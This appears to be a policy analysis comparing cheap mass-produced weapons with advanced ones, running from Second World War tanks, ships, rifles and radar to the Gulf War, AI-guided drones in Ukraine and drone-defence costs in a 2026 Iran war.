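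Germany sent about 200 new Panthers to the same battle. By the evening of 10 July, the sixth day, about ten were still fighting at the front, and 100 needed repair, 44 of them because of breakdowns. The Panther later improved. Tank and AFV News' *From the Editor* (2015) cites a German report of March 1944 in which one unit said its engines now lasted 700 to 1,000 kilometres and the final drives, the gears that turn the tracks, had stopped failing. But the French army, which used Panthers after the war, put the average life of a final drive at only 150 kilometres.

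Weight made recovery and transport harder too. Crews had to fit narrower tracks to a Tiger before it could travel by rail, and many bridges could not carry it. The Americans had to ship every tank across an ocean, which was a good reason to prefer a weight of about 30 tonnes.

A popular claim is that it took five Shermans to beat a Panther. Hardison (1954), of the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, reconstructed 86 fights from the records of two American armoured divisions, and his figures don't support it. Thirty of the fights were between Shermans and Panthers:

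| Who fired first | Fights | Shermans lost | Panthers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 24 | 7 of 145 | 69 of 110 |
| Germans | 4 | 9 of 26 | 3 of 13 |
| Unknown | 2 | 5 of 17 | 0 of 24 |

The Americans had only about 1.3 Shermans for each Panther and lost far fewer tanks. But in 19 of the fights the Panthers were advancing on Shermans that fired first, and Hardison warns that his sample is too limited to rank the two tanks.

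The data are better evidence for the value of seeing the enemy first. Across all types of weapon, the side that fired first lost about 10 percent of the weapons it used, and the other side lost 40 percent. Towed anti-tank guns, which were far cheaper than tanks, also benefited from firing first. In nine fights, 19 German guns fired first at 107 Shermans and destroyed 25 of them, while three guns were lost. Hardison advised tank designers to help crews find the enemy sooner and score a killing hit faster. On-board vision software could help with both.

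### Liberty ships and their cracked hulls

The Liberty ship was a slow American cargo vessel. It had an outdated steam engine because the makers of modern turbines were busy with warships. Shipyards welded large prefabricated sections together instead of riveting the hull plate by plate. The first ships took about 230 days to build, and the average later fell to about 42. American yards built 2,710 Liberty ships, and by 1943 the Allies were launching merchant ships faster than German submarines could sink them.

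Some of the hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, showed that the steel became brittle in cold water. Cracks often began at the square corners of the hatches, where stress was greatest. In a riveted hull a crack tends to stop at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is in effect one piece of steel, so a crack can run all the way around it. Shipyards rounded the corners and riveted on straps to stop the cracks.

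An American board of investigation found fractures in 970 of 4,694 welded merchant ships of all types, and attributed the loss of eight ships to them. Building Liberty ships 2 percent more slowly would have left the Allies with 54 fewer. Waiting for better hulls would probably have been a mistake in 1942, when submarines sank more than a thousand ships, although sailors bore the risk of fractures.

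The Allies were also lucky that the flaw was not worse. All the ships shared a design and used similar steel, so a more serious flaw could have disabled much of the fleet at once. A force whose drones all use the same vision model runs a similar risk.

### The Kalashnikov, the M14 and the M16

The Soviet AK-47 is so well known as a simple, dependable weapon that campaigners have called autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Its cartridge was shorter than the American M14's and had less range and penetration. But the ammunition took less material to make and was easier to ship, and a soldier could control the rifle on automatic fire, according to the US Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968). The M14 was so hard to control on automatic that the Army let most soldiers fire only single shots. The more powerful rifle was therefore worse at producing the volume of fire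 that American troops had found they needed in Korea.

The AK-47 was hard to make at first. Soviet factories rejected so many of the original stamped-steel receivers (the body of the rifle) that for most of the 1950s they machined the part from solid steel instead. They also plated the chamber, which holds the cartridge, with chromium to prevent corrosion.

The M16 came to Vietnam without that plating. It was a more advanced design than either of the other rifles, with a light body and a small, very fast bullet. In a 1959 field experiment, five to seven men with an early version, the AR-15, were as effective as ten men with M14s. The AR-15 malfunctioned 14.3 times per 1,000 rounds in tests up to 1962, compared with 11.6 for the M14, which had been in development for much longer.

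The rifle then got worse because the Army needed ammunition in quantity. According to Time's *Defense*, the chemical company Du Pont told the Army in 1964 that it could not mass-produce the original propellant to the required standard. The Army approved ball powder instead, which made the rifle fire faster and malfunction more. Bartocci considers the new powder a reasonable choice, but says the Army sent it to Vietnam without testing it properly in the rifle. He blames the most serious failures on the unplated chamber. When it corroded, the empty cartridge case could stick inside, and the soldier could not fire again until he had cleared it.

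Poor training and supply made the problem worse. Army technicians who arrived in Vietnam in October 1966 found dirty rifles, worn parts and too few manuals. Cleaning rods were scarce and broke easily, HistoryNet reports. When members of Congress interviewed troops in June 1967, at least half had experienced serious malfunctions. The Marine Corps inspected its rifles and found that about 65 percent were unserviceable because of pitted chambers.

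Fixing the M16 took more than three years after the new powder was approved. The Army adopted a part that slowed the rate of fire in December 1966 and a chromium-plated chamber in September 1967. Even in early 1968, 24 percent of the soldiers it surveyed said they had received no M16 training before reaching Vietnam. Factory tests would not have revealed how often the rifle could malfunction. It averaged one malfunction in 1,922 rounds during acceptance firing, but one in 296 during tests in Panama.

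Once its faults were fixed, the M16 and its descendants served for decades. In 1974 the Soviet army adopted the AK-74, a Kalashnikov that also fired a small, fast bullet. The M16 was better designed, and the advanced idea behind it was right, but for several years the soldiers who carried it would have been safer with a more dependable rifle.

### Watson-Watt's "third best"

Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of British radar, had a rule for when to stop improving a design. Glueckstein (2022) quotes him as saying "Give them the third best to go on with", because the second best arrives too late and the best never arrives.

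In February 1935 his team detected a bomber by picking up radio waves from a BBC transmitter that had bounced off the aircraft. According to Engineering News (2016), he then insisted on using commercial transmitters and receivers because there was no time to develop new ones. When war began in 1939, Britain had about 20 radar stations along its coast. Adolf Galland, who commanded Germany's fighters, later wrote that the radar and control network gave the British an advantage that Germany never overcame.

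The third-best radar system had an important gap. Its stations faced the sea, so once bombers had crossed the coast, the British relied mainly on observers with field glasses, who could track them by day but not at night. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar* faults the scientists and Fighter Command for not foreseeing that Britain would need radar inland. Inland radar became effective only in early 1941, too late for the night raids on British cities. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* goes further and calls radar's pivotal role in the Battle of Britain a myth.

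Watson-Watt's rule is about timing. A force should put a usable version of a technology into service before it needs it, then keep working on a better one, as Britain did with the much better radar it fitted to ships and aircraft later in the war. People often cite the rule to defend simple technology, but even his third-best radar was among the most advanced equipment any country had.

### The proximity fuze and the flying bomb

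A proximity fuze is a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell. It sends out a signal and sets off the shell when the signal reflects off a nearby target. Before it existed, anti-aircraft gunners had to set a timer by estimating when the shell would reach the aircraft. The fuze was very hard to build because its glass vacuum tubes had to survive about 20,000 times the force of gravity when the gun fired. American industry still made about 22 million of them, and the price fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945.

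The proximity fuze had its best-known success against a cheap weapon, the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying a bomb. Germany launched about 10,000 of them at Britain. In the first week after the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast in July 1944, the guns shot down 17 percent of the V-1s that entered their zone. By the last week of August they were shooting down 74 percent. The gunners had also received better radar and a computer that aimed the guns, so not all of the improvement came from the fuze.

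The V-1 had a favourable cost-exchange ratio, the measure that advocates of cheap drones prefer. In November 1944 the British Air Ministry estimated that the campaign had cost Britain nearly four times as much as it had cost Germany. That ratio did not save Germany, which was losing the rest of the war. The Allies could afford the expense, and their armies were meanwhile capturing the launch sites.

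The Allies at first restricted the fuze to places where unexploded shells would fall into the sea, so that Germany could not recover one and copy the fuze. Protecting this lead kept Allied artillery in Europe from using it against ground troops until December 1944.

### The atomic bomb

The United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb and exploded three in 1945, one in a test and two over Japanese cities. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29s carrying conventional bombs to do the damage that one B-29 did to Hiroshima.

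In 1945, a large force of ordinary bombers could still do as much damage as an atomic bomb. In one night in March, about 280 B-29s burned a large part of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. But an atomic attack needed far fewer aircraft and crews, and no increase in the number of ordinary bombs could have kept up with the hydrogen bombs that followed. The atomic bomb also came too late to use against Germany, whose own research had prompted the project. Historians still disagree about how far the bomb, rather than the Soviet declaration of war, led Japan to surrender.

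The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical test of whether a breakthrough gives its owner a decisive military advantage. It lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During that time the Soviets tightened their control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, although the United States had about 50 bombs by mid-1948. A small stock of very powerful weapons did not let the Americans dictate terms. But the United States never seriously tried to stop the Soviet bomb programme by force, so the episode doesn't show what a more aggressive government could have done with the same lead.

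### Precision weapons in 1991 and Biddle's reply

In the Gulf War, American F-117 stealth aircraft flew about 1,300 missions, many over heavily defended Baghdad, and none was lost. A 1997 GAO review found that guided weapons made up about 8 percent of the munitions coalition aircraft dropped and 84 percent of the cost. It also put the F-117's hit rate at between 41 and 60 percent, good but well below the 80 percent the Air Force had reported.

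In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) accepts that technology mattered in the 1991 Gulf War but argues that it produced such a one-sided result only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. He argues that air attacks alone cannot explain this, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived them and at least 600 of those belonged to units that fought back. Nor, in his view, can better tanks. The US Marines mostly had 1960s tanks without thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In exercises in the Californian desert, American units with the most modern tanks usually lost to a skilled opponent simulating a force with older Soviet tanks.

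His main evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry attacked an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed where the tanks were and did not stop American shells. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were in air-raid shelters when the attack began. The Americans destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

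American researchers had built a detailed computer simulation of the battle, which let them change one factor at a time. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles:

| Change to the simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but dig in badly | about 2 |
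| Americans lack thermal sights; Iraqis make both mistakes | 16 |
| Americans lack thermal sights; Iraqis receive a warning but dig in badly | 39 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air; Iraqis make both mistakes | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out instead of together | more than 25 |

Correcting only one of the two Iraqi mistakes made little difference while the Americans had all their technology, because the other still let them win easily. Correcting both was devastating for the Americans, because their thermal sights could not detect tanks hidden below ground until they were close, and by then the Iraqi crews were at their guns.

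Biddle concludes that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference between skilled ones. He therefore opposes cutting training to pay for newer weapons. By his argument, a government preparing to fight a capable opponent should expect a technological lead to help less than it appeared to in the Gulf War.

The simulation covers a single battle, and its results depend on how well it represents crews under fire. Press's *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* also plays down the air campaign, calling it "neither sufficient nor necessary" for victory. The Dupuy Institute describes a debate in which those who credit technology and those who credit skill each think the war proved them right.

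Technology also matters a good deal in Biddle's results. Against an Iraqi force that made both mistakes, taking away the thermal sights and control of the air raised American losses from two vehicles to 40. Few armies avoid every mistake, and an army with better sensors and faster analysis will find more of its enemy's mistakes.

### Why these cases can mislead

The side that wins with large numbers of simple weapons has often had the larger economy. The economic historian Harrison (1998) points out that national output limits what a country can spend on equipment, transport and rations. The United States built 49,000 Sherman tanks as well as advanced weapons such as the proximity fuze, the B-29 and the atomic bomb. Because it could afford both, its victory does not show which kind of spending was wiser.

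The Soviet Union is better evidence for simple weapons. By 1942 its economy was smaller than Germany's, yet it built about 24,000 tanks that year while Germany built about 6,000. Simple designs were only part of the reason. The Soviet government also put more than 60 percent of national output into the war, and civilians suffered terribly as a result. American trucks and food let Soviet factories concentrate on weapons.

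Another problem is that people forget simple weapons that failed. Late in the war, Germany designed a cheap, partly wooden jet fighter, the He 162, in about three months and planned to build thousands a month. Bad glue helped cause a fatal crash during testing, and the few that reached combat units achieved almost nothing. Japan released more than 9,000 bomb-carrying balloons across the Pacific, and they killed six people in the United States.

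Expensive failures are easier to remember. Histories of the Second World War nearly always mention Germany's V-2 rocket, which was technically impressive but used scarce money and engineers. More people died making it in forced-labour camps than died in its attacks.

Simple weapons can seem more successful than advanced ones if historians forget more of their failures. Suppose that governments developed 100 weapons of each kind, and that 20 of each succeeded. If historians remember every success, 40 of the advanced failures and only two of the simple ones, simple weapons will seem to have succeeded 91 percent of the time (20 of 22) and advanced ones 33 percent (20 of 60), although the true rate for both was 20 percent. A fairer study would start from a list of every weapon governments approved, before anyone knew the results.

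Definitions can also bias the comparison. The *Survey of Allied tank casualties in World War II* counts any tank that could not fight or move, whether a shell, a breakdown or mud had stopped it. An unreliable tank therefore looks much worse in the survey than in a list of destroyed tanks. It is also easy to call a weapon "simple" after it has won, as radar shows.

### When each approach worked

A simple weapon had to be able to damage the enemy's best equipment, which kept improving. The T-34's original 76-millimetre gun struggled to penetrate the front of a Tiger, so in 1944 Soviet factories began fitting an 85-millimetre gun. They kept most of the tank the same, and production stayed high. A design that could not be upgraded this way would have become useless, however many were built.

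Armies that relied on quantity also needed a supply of people. The Soviet Union could lose tens of thousands of tanks and keep fighting because it had workshops to repair damaged ones and new crews to replace the many who were killed. Uncrewed weapons reduce this need, but they still require pilots and mechanics.

Speed justified lower quality when waiting was more dangerous than the defect. Cracks in Liberty ships were a small problem compared with submarine attacks, and incomplete radar in 1940 was more useful than complete radar would have been in 1942. The Army had less excuse for its haste with the M16, because it already had a working rifle and could have tested the new powder before sending it to Vietnam.

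Advanced technology was worthwhile when it did a job that would have cost much more to do with more of the old equipment. It also had to arrive in time and in sufficient quantity, and the enemy had to have no quick way to counter it. In 1991, Iraq could have countered its opponents' technology by digging in its tanks and posting reliable lookouts, but its army lacked the skill to do so.

The proximity fuze was both advanced and practical to make in quantity, because its difficult part was small enough to mass-produce and fitted ordinary shells. Guidance software for drones could follow the same pattern. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, although every drone still needs a camera and a processor. In most other advanced weapons, complexity has added to the cost of every unit built.

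## How cheap drones with modest AI have performed in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have used large numbers of drones with modest AI against an enemy who keeps looking for ways to stop them. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones accounted for more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This is one side's claim, and it covers drones of every kind. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), drones under full human control were still far more common than AI-assisted ones at the end of 2025 and caused most of the wounds. The success of drones is therefore weak evidence for the value of the AI on some of them.

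### How terminal guidance gets past jamming

An FPV pilot sends commands to the drone by radio, and the drone sends video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, which drowns out the signal most easily near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. The picture breaks up, the drone stops responding, and it crashes or flies off course. Both armies put jammers around command bunkers and artillery positions and on tanks and air-defence vehicles, so the most valuable targets are often the hardest to hit. Even without jamming, hills or the curve of the Earth can cut the link when a drone dives at a distant target.

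Terminal guidance gets round this if the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. Grossman and Goldman explain that the software takes the marked patch of the image and scores patches in each later frame by how likely they are to show the same object. The drone steers towards the best match, and the process repeats until it hits. Soldiers call this pixel lock, and it works without the software having to identify what type of object the target is.

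Pixel lock has improved quickly. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian firm, makes a module called Underdog that other manufacturers' drones can carry. Early versions could steer a drone through its last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the fifth version could steer one through its last 2,000. The fifth version could therefore still reach its target if a jammer broke the link to the pilot a kilometre away, which would have defeated the early versions.

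The New York Times describes a Ukrainian attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It lost its signal during the dive but kept going and hit the warehouse wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone inside, but the pilot expected the Russians to move.

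### Weather, decoys and wrong locks

Pixel lock works best when the target stands out. In a test that NORDA staged for the newspaper, a drone chased a car around farm fields for half an hour and the driver could not escape it. But the test took place in daylight, the car was slow and alone, and no branches or power lines were in the way. In poor light or fog, the camera image has less contrast for the software to follow. In a column of similar trucks, the best match in the next frame may be the wrong truck. Ukrainian officials and manufacturers told CSIS that sensors malfunctioned in harsh weather and that software performed poorly against fast or camouflaged targets.

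Decoys are a problem for the simplest systems. According to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the guidance on Russia's cheap Molniya drone follows a moving object that contrasts with its background, without identifying it. If the operator marks a dummy vehicle, the drone will attack it. More advanced software recognises types of equipment, and CSIS reports that it can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people. Its makers have to keep retraining it on new images because the enemy changes the disguises. Nets and metal cages stop drones regardless of how they are guided.

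Mistakes are harder to correct once the drone loses its link to the pilot, who can no longer see where it is heading or call off the attack. The risk is greater when software chooses the target. Ukrainian specialists found no modem or other link to an operator in the Russian V2U drones they recovered in October and November 2025. Such drones have no control link to jam, but no operator can call off their attacks either. Bondar cites a reported case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked.

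Technicians told The New York Times that AI-assisted weapons tended to be brittle, limited in what they could do, and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. They included a captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, one of the country's most sophisticated units.

### Hit rates with and without AI guidance

CSIS gives a much more favourable estimate. It says AI navigation raises the success rate of attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

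These figures come from interviews, some of them with the manufacturers, and a drone counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Nobody tested the two kinds of drone on the same targets in the same conditions. CSIS also says that AI makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. That is at the low end of its own ranges, which imply an improvement of between 3.5 times (from 20 to 70 percent) and eight times (from 10 to 80 percent).

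The captain and CSIS could both be right. Guidance software may raise an average pilot's success rate under jamming to about the 70 to 75 percent that Joshi gives for an elite pilot, while adding little for an expert with a clear signal. It can also extend an expert's reach. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot who had hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away said there was "absolutely no way" he could have done it unaided.

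The evidence on the Bumblebee's performance is weaker than its fame suggests. DroneXL reports that its hit rate of over 70 percent and its count of more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 both come from a sales pamphlet. Pilots told The New York Times that they had since flown thousands more, but the number of flights shows only that units were using the drone. In a report on a damaged Bumblebee, Russian intelligence, which had no reason to promote the drone, praised its electronics and predicted that the technology would prove effective, but also listed the faults one would expect in a prototype.

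The AI would be worth its price even if its makers have greatly exaggerated its disputed effect on hit rates. The $448 drone with the $70 TFL-1 module would cost about $378 without it. The plain drone costs $2,520 per hit at a hit rate of 15 percent, while the one with the module costs about $600 per hit at 75 percent. The module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 15 to 18 percent.

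This is less true of expensive modules like the $1,500 Skynode S, which would have to raise the same drone's hit rate to about 75 percent to break even. Such a module would be much easier to justify on a larger drone, or where trained pilots are scarcer than money.

### How many drones carry it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. It probably fell well short, since human-controlled drones were still much more common at the end of that year. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, described limited AI additions to new drones for specific tasks such as target locking.

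*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting became common on FPV drones in 2025 and by July 2026 had spread to "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe thinks the spread to middle-strike drones may prove decisive, because they have been hitting Russian convoys relentlessly since the spring.

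It is hard to find a reliable figure for the share of Ukrainian drones that had AI in 2026. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. With the 33,000 Skynode modules in the American contract and the 50,000 Shrike drones whose delivery began in July 2026, the total is more than 133,000, or about 3 percent of the four million drones a year that Ukraine could already make in late 2024. The true share must be higher, since other firms also sell modules, but these figures don't show that most Ukrainian drones have AI. Russia may have gone further with some models. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic AI functions.

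### The fibre-optic cable

Armies also use fibre-optic drones, which avoid jamming without AI. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and commands and video travel along the cable as light instead of by radio. The pilot also has a sharp picture until impact, and so can change targets or abandon the attack.

| | Terminal guidance | Fibre-optic cable |
|---|---|---|
| What jamming can still do | Cut the link before the pilot has marked a target | Nothing to the control link |
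| Reach | As far as the drone can fly and find its way | The length of the cable |
| Added weight | A small module | A spool that takes up payload and battery life |
| Pilot's control in the last seconds | Often lost | Kept |
| Main weakness | A lost or mistaken lock | A snagged or broken cable |

The Vyriy Opto 10, a highly ranked Ukrainian fibre-optic drone, has a 20-kilometre cable, carries a 1-kilogram payload and costs about $2,000 with a thermal camera, according to Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it*. The Atlantic Council puts the range of such drones at more than 30 kilometres. Guidance software is cheaper than a cable, at $70 for a simple module, and leaves more room for explosives.

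Russia was the first to use fiber-optic drones on a large scale. The Atlantic Council says they helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable over seven months of fighting, before Ukrainian troops withdrew in March 2025. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, conceded that Russia was ahead in both the number of these drones and the range of their uses, according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). His admission is more credible than the figure of 50,000 a month for Russia's Knyaz Vandal, which appears in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) but comes from the manufacturer.

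Ukraine then caught up fast. Its military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through the state procurement agency in 2025. *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (Euromaidan Press) reports that by April 2026 the military had received more than 92 percent as many again, at almost three times the previous year's monthly rate. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models rose from about a fifth of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard to 70 percent. These are official Ukrainian figures, but they cover purchases and use, which are easier to count than hits.

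The rush for fibre-optic cable pushed up component prices so sharply that Ukraine's defence ministry had to change its contracts to keep deliveries going. In January 2026 an officer in the Khartia Brigade told Ukrainska Pravda that direct state supply met at most a third of units' demand. China leads the world in making optical fibre, and its close ties with Russia give Russia an advantage in getting it.

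Bondar argues that the Molniya's guidance software makes it about as resistant to jamming as a cable would, without the weight. But Russian forces have started fitting cables to some Molniya-2 drones, which suggests that the software is not a full substitute. ISW notes that footage of the cable-fitted drones first appeared in September 2025, from the Kherson area.

Whether a cable or AI guidance works better seems to depend on distance. Within 20 or 30 kilometres of the pilot, a cable gives more control, and units that can get fibre-optic drones have chosen them in very large numbers. No practical cable reaches a convoy 150 miles away, so AI guidance has the larger role there. The two can also be combined. Davis points out that a cable can connect a drone to a computer on the ground that is much heavier than any it could carry.

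### What the Lancet figures measure

Russia has used the Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, to attack Ukrainian artillery and air defences since early in the war. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) gives the usual figures of about 2,800 recorded strikes by mid-2024, a price of $30,000 to $35,000 each, and a Russian-claimed hit rate of 77.7 percent.

Ruzic's sources for the strikes include LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that collects footage of attacks. He also cites a news headline that gives 2,800 as the number of launches. If that is right, a 77.7 percent hit rate means about 2,200 hits. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target, because crews can often repair a damaged gun.

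A more basic flaw in counts based on published video is that armies prefer to publish their successes. Suppose Russia launched 1,000 Lancets and 300 hit, a true hit rate of 30 percent. If it released footage of 90 percent of the hits and 10 percent of the misses, the public would see 270 hits and 70 misses, an apparent hit rate of 79 percent.

The Lancet could still be good value. At the claimed hit rate, each hit costs about $39,000 to $45,000. At 25 percent, each would cost $120,000 to $140,000, a small fraction of the several million dollars that a self-propelled gun or air-defence launcher costs. Bondar puts the weapon's price nearer $50,000, which doesn't change the conclusion.

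It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, because the hit rate, which is itself uncertain, also depends on people and other drones. A separate reconnaissance drone usually finds the target, and people choose it and send the Lancet its coordinates. One Lancet operator has said he can switch on a feature called "Ira" to finish the attack, and Bondar traces the name to software that ZALA sells for civilian uses such as inspecting energy sites. ZALA has also credited the Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way.

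Russia has since relied more on a simpler drone, the Molniya. Volunteers developed it in garage workshops out of foam and plywood, and the state paid for mass production after it had worked at the front. It cost about $300 at first, and a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. Bondar considers its capabilities similar to the Lancet's. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets, but these figures don't measure which weapon did more damage.

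### Commercial chips in Russian weapons

Sanctions have not kept AI hardware out of Russian drones. Bondar went through a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts from captured and crashed Russian weapons and picked out 705 that could support AI on a drone:

| Type of part | Number found | Share from US-based companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

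Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of them, but Western chips still reach Russia mainly through China. Besides the NVIDIA Jetson Orin modules in the V2U and the Shahed, the database lists an older Jetson in a ZALA reconnaissance drone.

The table overstates how much AI Russia has in the field, because Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI. But it still suggests that an army can equip drones with adequate AI without making advanced chips of its own. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition model from 2020. Russia's national AI strategy likewise aims to adapt models that others have developed, and leaves frontier research to the United States and China.

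### Advanced drones that disappointed

Some American drones did badly in Ukraine. Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, acknowledged to The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the company's earlier model had not been very successful at the front, where Russian jamming sent drones off course. Skydio responded with a new model that can change radio frequencies. By March 2025, according to CSIS, Skydio's drones were connected to Delta, the Ukrainian defence ministry's battlefield information system. The Wall Street Journal also reported in 2025 that Ukrainian troops had stopped using Altius attack drones from Anduril, an American defence start-up, because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

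Skydio's immediate problem was its drones' vulnerability to jamming, and such a weakness can last when updates are slow. Ruzic says that Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while ZALA responds to operators' complaints about the Lancet within weeks. High prices make the problem worse because they leave a unit with few drones to lose while it learns what works.

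Not all expensive Western weapons have failed. Germany's IRIS-T air-defence missiles have a reported hit rate above 95 percent, and their manufacturer has kept updating the software with lessons from combat. Some Russian systems have also disappointed. The Kronshtadt company promised AI-assisted operators and swarms for its large Orion and Grom drones. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down the Orion, no use of the swarms has been confirmed, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

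Training made a difference that doesn't show up in a drone's specifications. In August 2024 Russia set up the Rubicon centre, an elite drone unit and school whose instructors also fight. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics where it operated, including attacks on the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone teams depend on. Bondar concludes that training, more than hardware alone, determines results, which supports the case for adoption. But the centre also took over experienced volunteer units, so some of the improvement may have come from putting the best pilots in one place.

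### A war without air superiority

Neither side can fly aircraft freely over the front, because both have too many air-defence missiles. Small drones do much of the work that bombers and attack helicopters might otherwise do. Drone crews, workshops and depots also survive more easily than they would if the enemy controlled the sky. Both armies are adding defences, including interceptor drones, but the war offers little evidence of how a drone force would fare against sustained air attack.

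Many units also use drones because they lack other weapons. Davis notes that the United States makes 50,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month, while a single Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones. A brigade that is short of shells will use drones on targets it would rather shell. Fedorov's 95 percent may therefore reflect which weapons Ukraine could get as much as which work best.

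No one in Ukraine has compared modest on-board AI with a far more capable system on the same targets. The hit rates compare drones that have modest AI with drones that have none. They strongly support using the $70 module, but a drone that could reliably tell a decoy from a tank in fog might be worth much more, and neither army has one to test.

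## How cheap drones fared against advanced forces in the 2026 Iran war

The 2026 Iran war is a better guide than the war in Ukraine to how cheap drones fare against air forces that can bomb the drones' launch sites and factories. The United States and Israel attacked with stealth fighters, cruise missiles and guided bombs. Iran replied mainly with ballistic missiles and Shahed-136 drones.

### The course of the war

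The war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The heaviest fighting lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and the memorandum expired on 17 August, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026).

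The war was still going on in early December. In late November ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks and continuing strikes, though the strikes were far less intense than in the first weeks. On 4 December CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported new attacks on tankers in the strait and an American blockade that had redirected at least 163 vessels.

### What it costs to stop a Shahed

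Horowitz and Kahn put the price of a Shahed-136 at between $20,000 and $50,000. A Patriot, one of the main American interceptors for ballistic missiles, costs about $4 million. If a defender fires one Patriot at a $35,000 drone, the cost-exchange ratio is:

$4,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 114

Drones made up about 71 percent of Iran's attacks across the Gulf. The heaviest day was 1 March, with 1,206 drones and missiles, and the daily total stayed between 190 and 392 for the next week. By 2 March, the third day of the war, the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles launched at it. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* puts the country's total for the first eight days of March at 1,422 drones and 246 missiles.

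Some Gulf states reported shooting down 80 to 90 percent of what Iran fired at them, which CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* compares to the best rates Ukraine has achieved. If the Emirates stopped 80 percent of the 1,422 drones, 284 got through, twice as many as the 142 that would have got through at 90 percent.

It is less clear how often anyone fired a Patriot at a Shahed. *The costs and failures of air defence in the Iran conflict* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, says that the Gulf states had fired hundreds of Patriots at Shaheds by the end of March. CSIS says that the United States and the Gulf states generally kept their Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles, and that the Gulf states used helicopters, aircraft and short-range ground defences against drones. American forces also had weapons designed to shoot down drones, such as the Coyote interceptor,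 which costs $125,000 a shot, less than four times the price of a Shahed.

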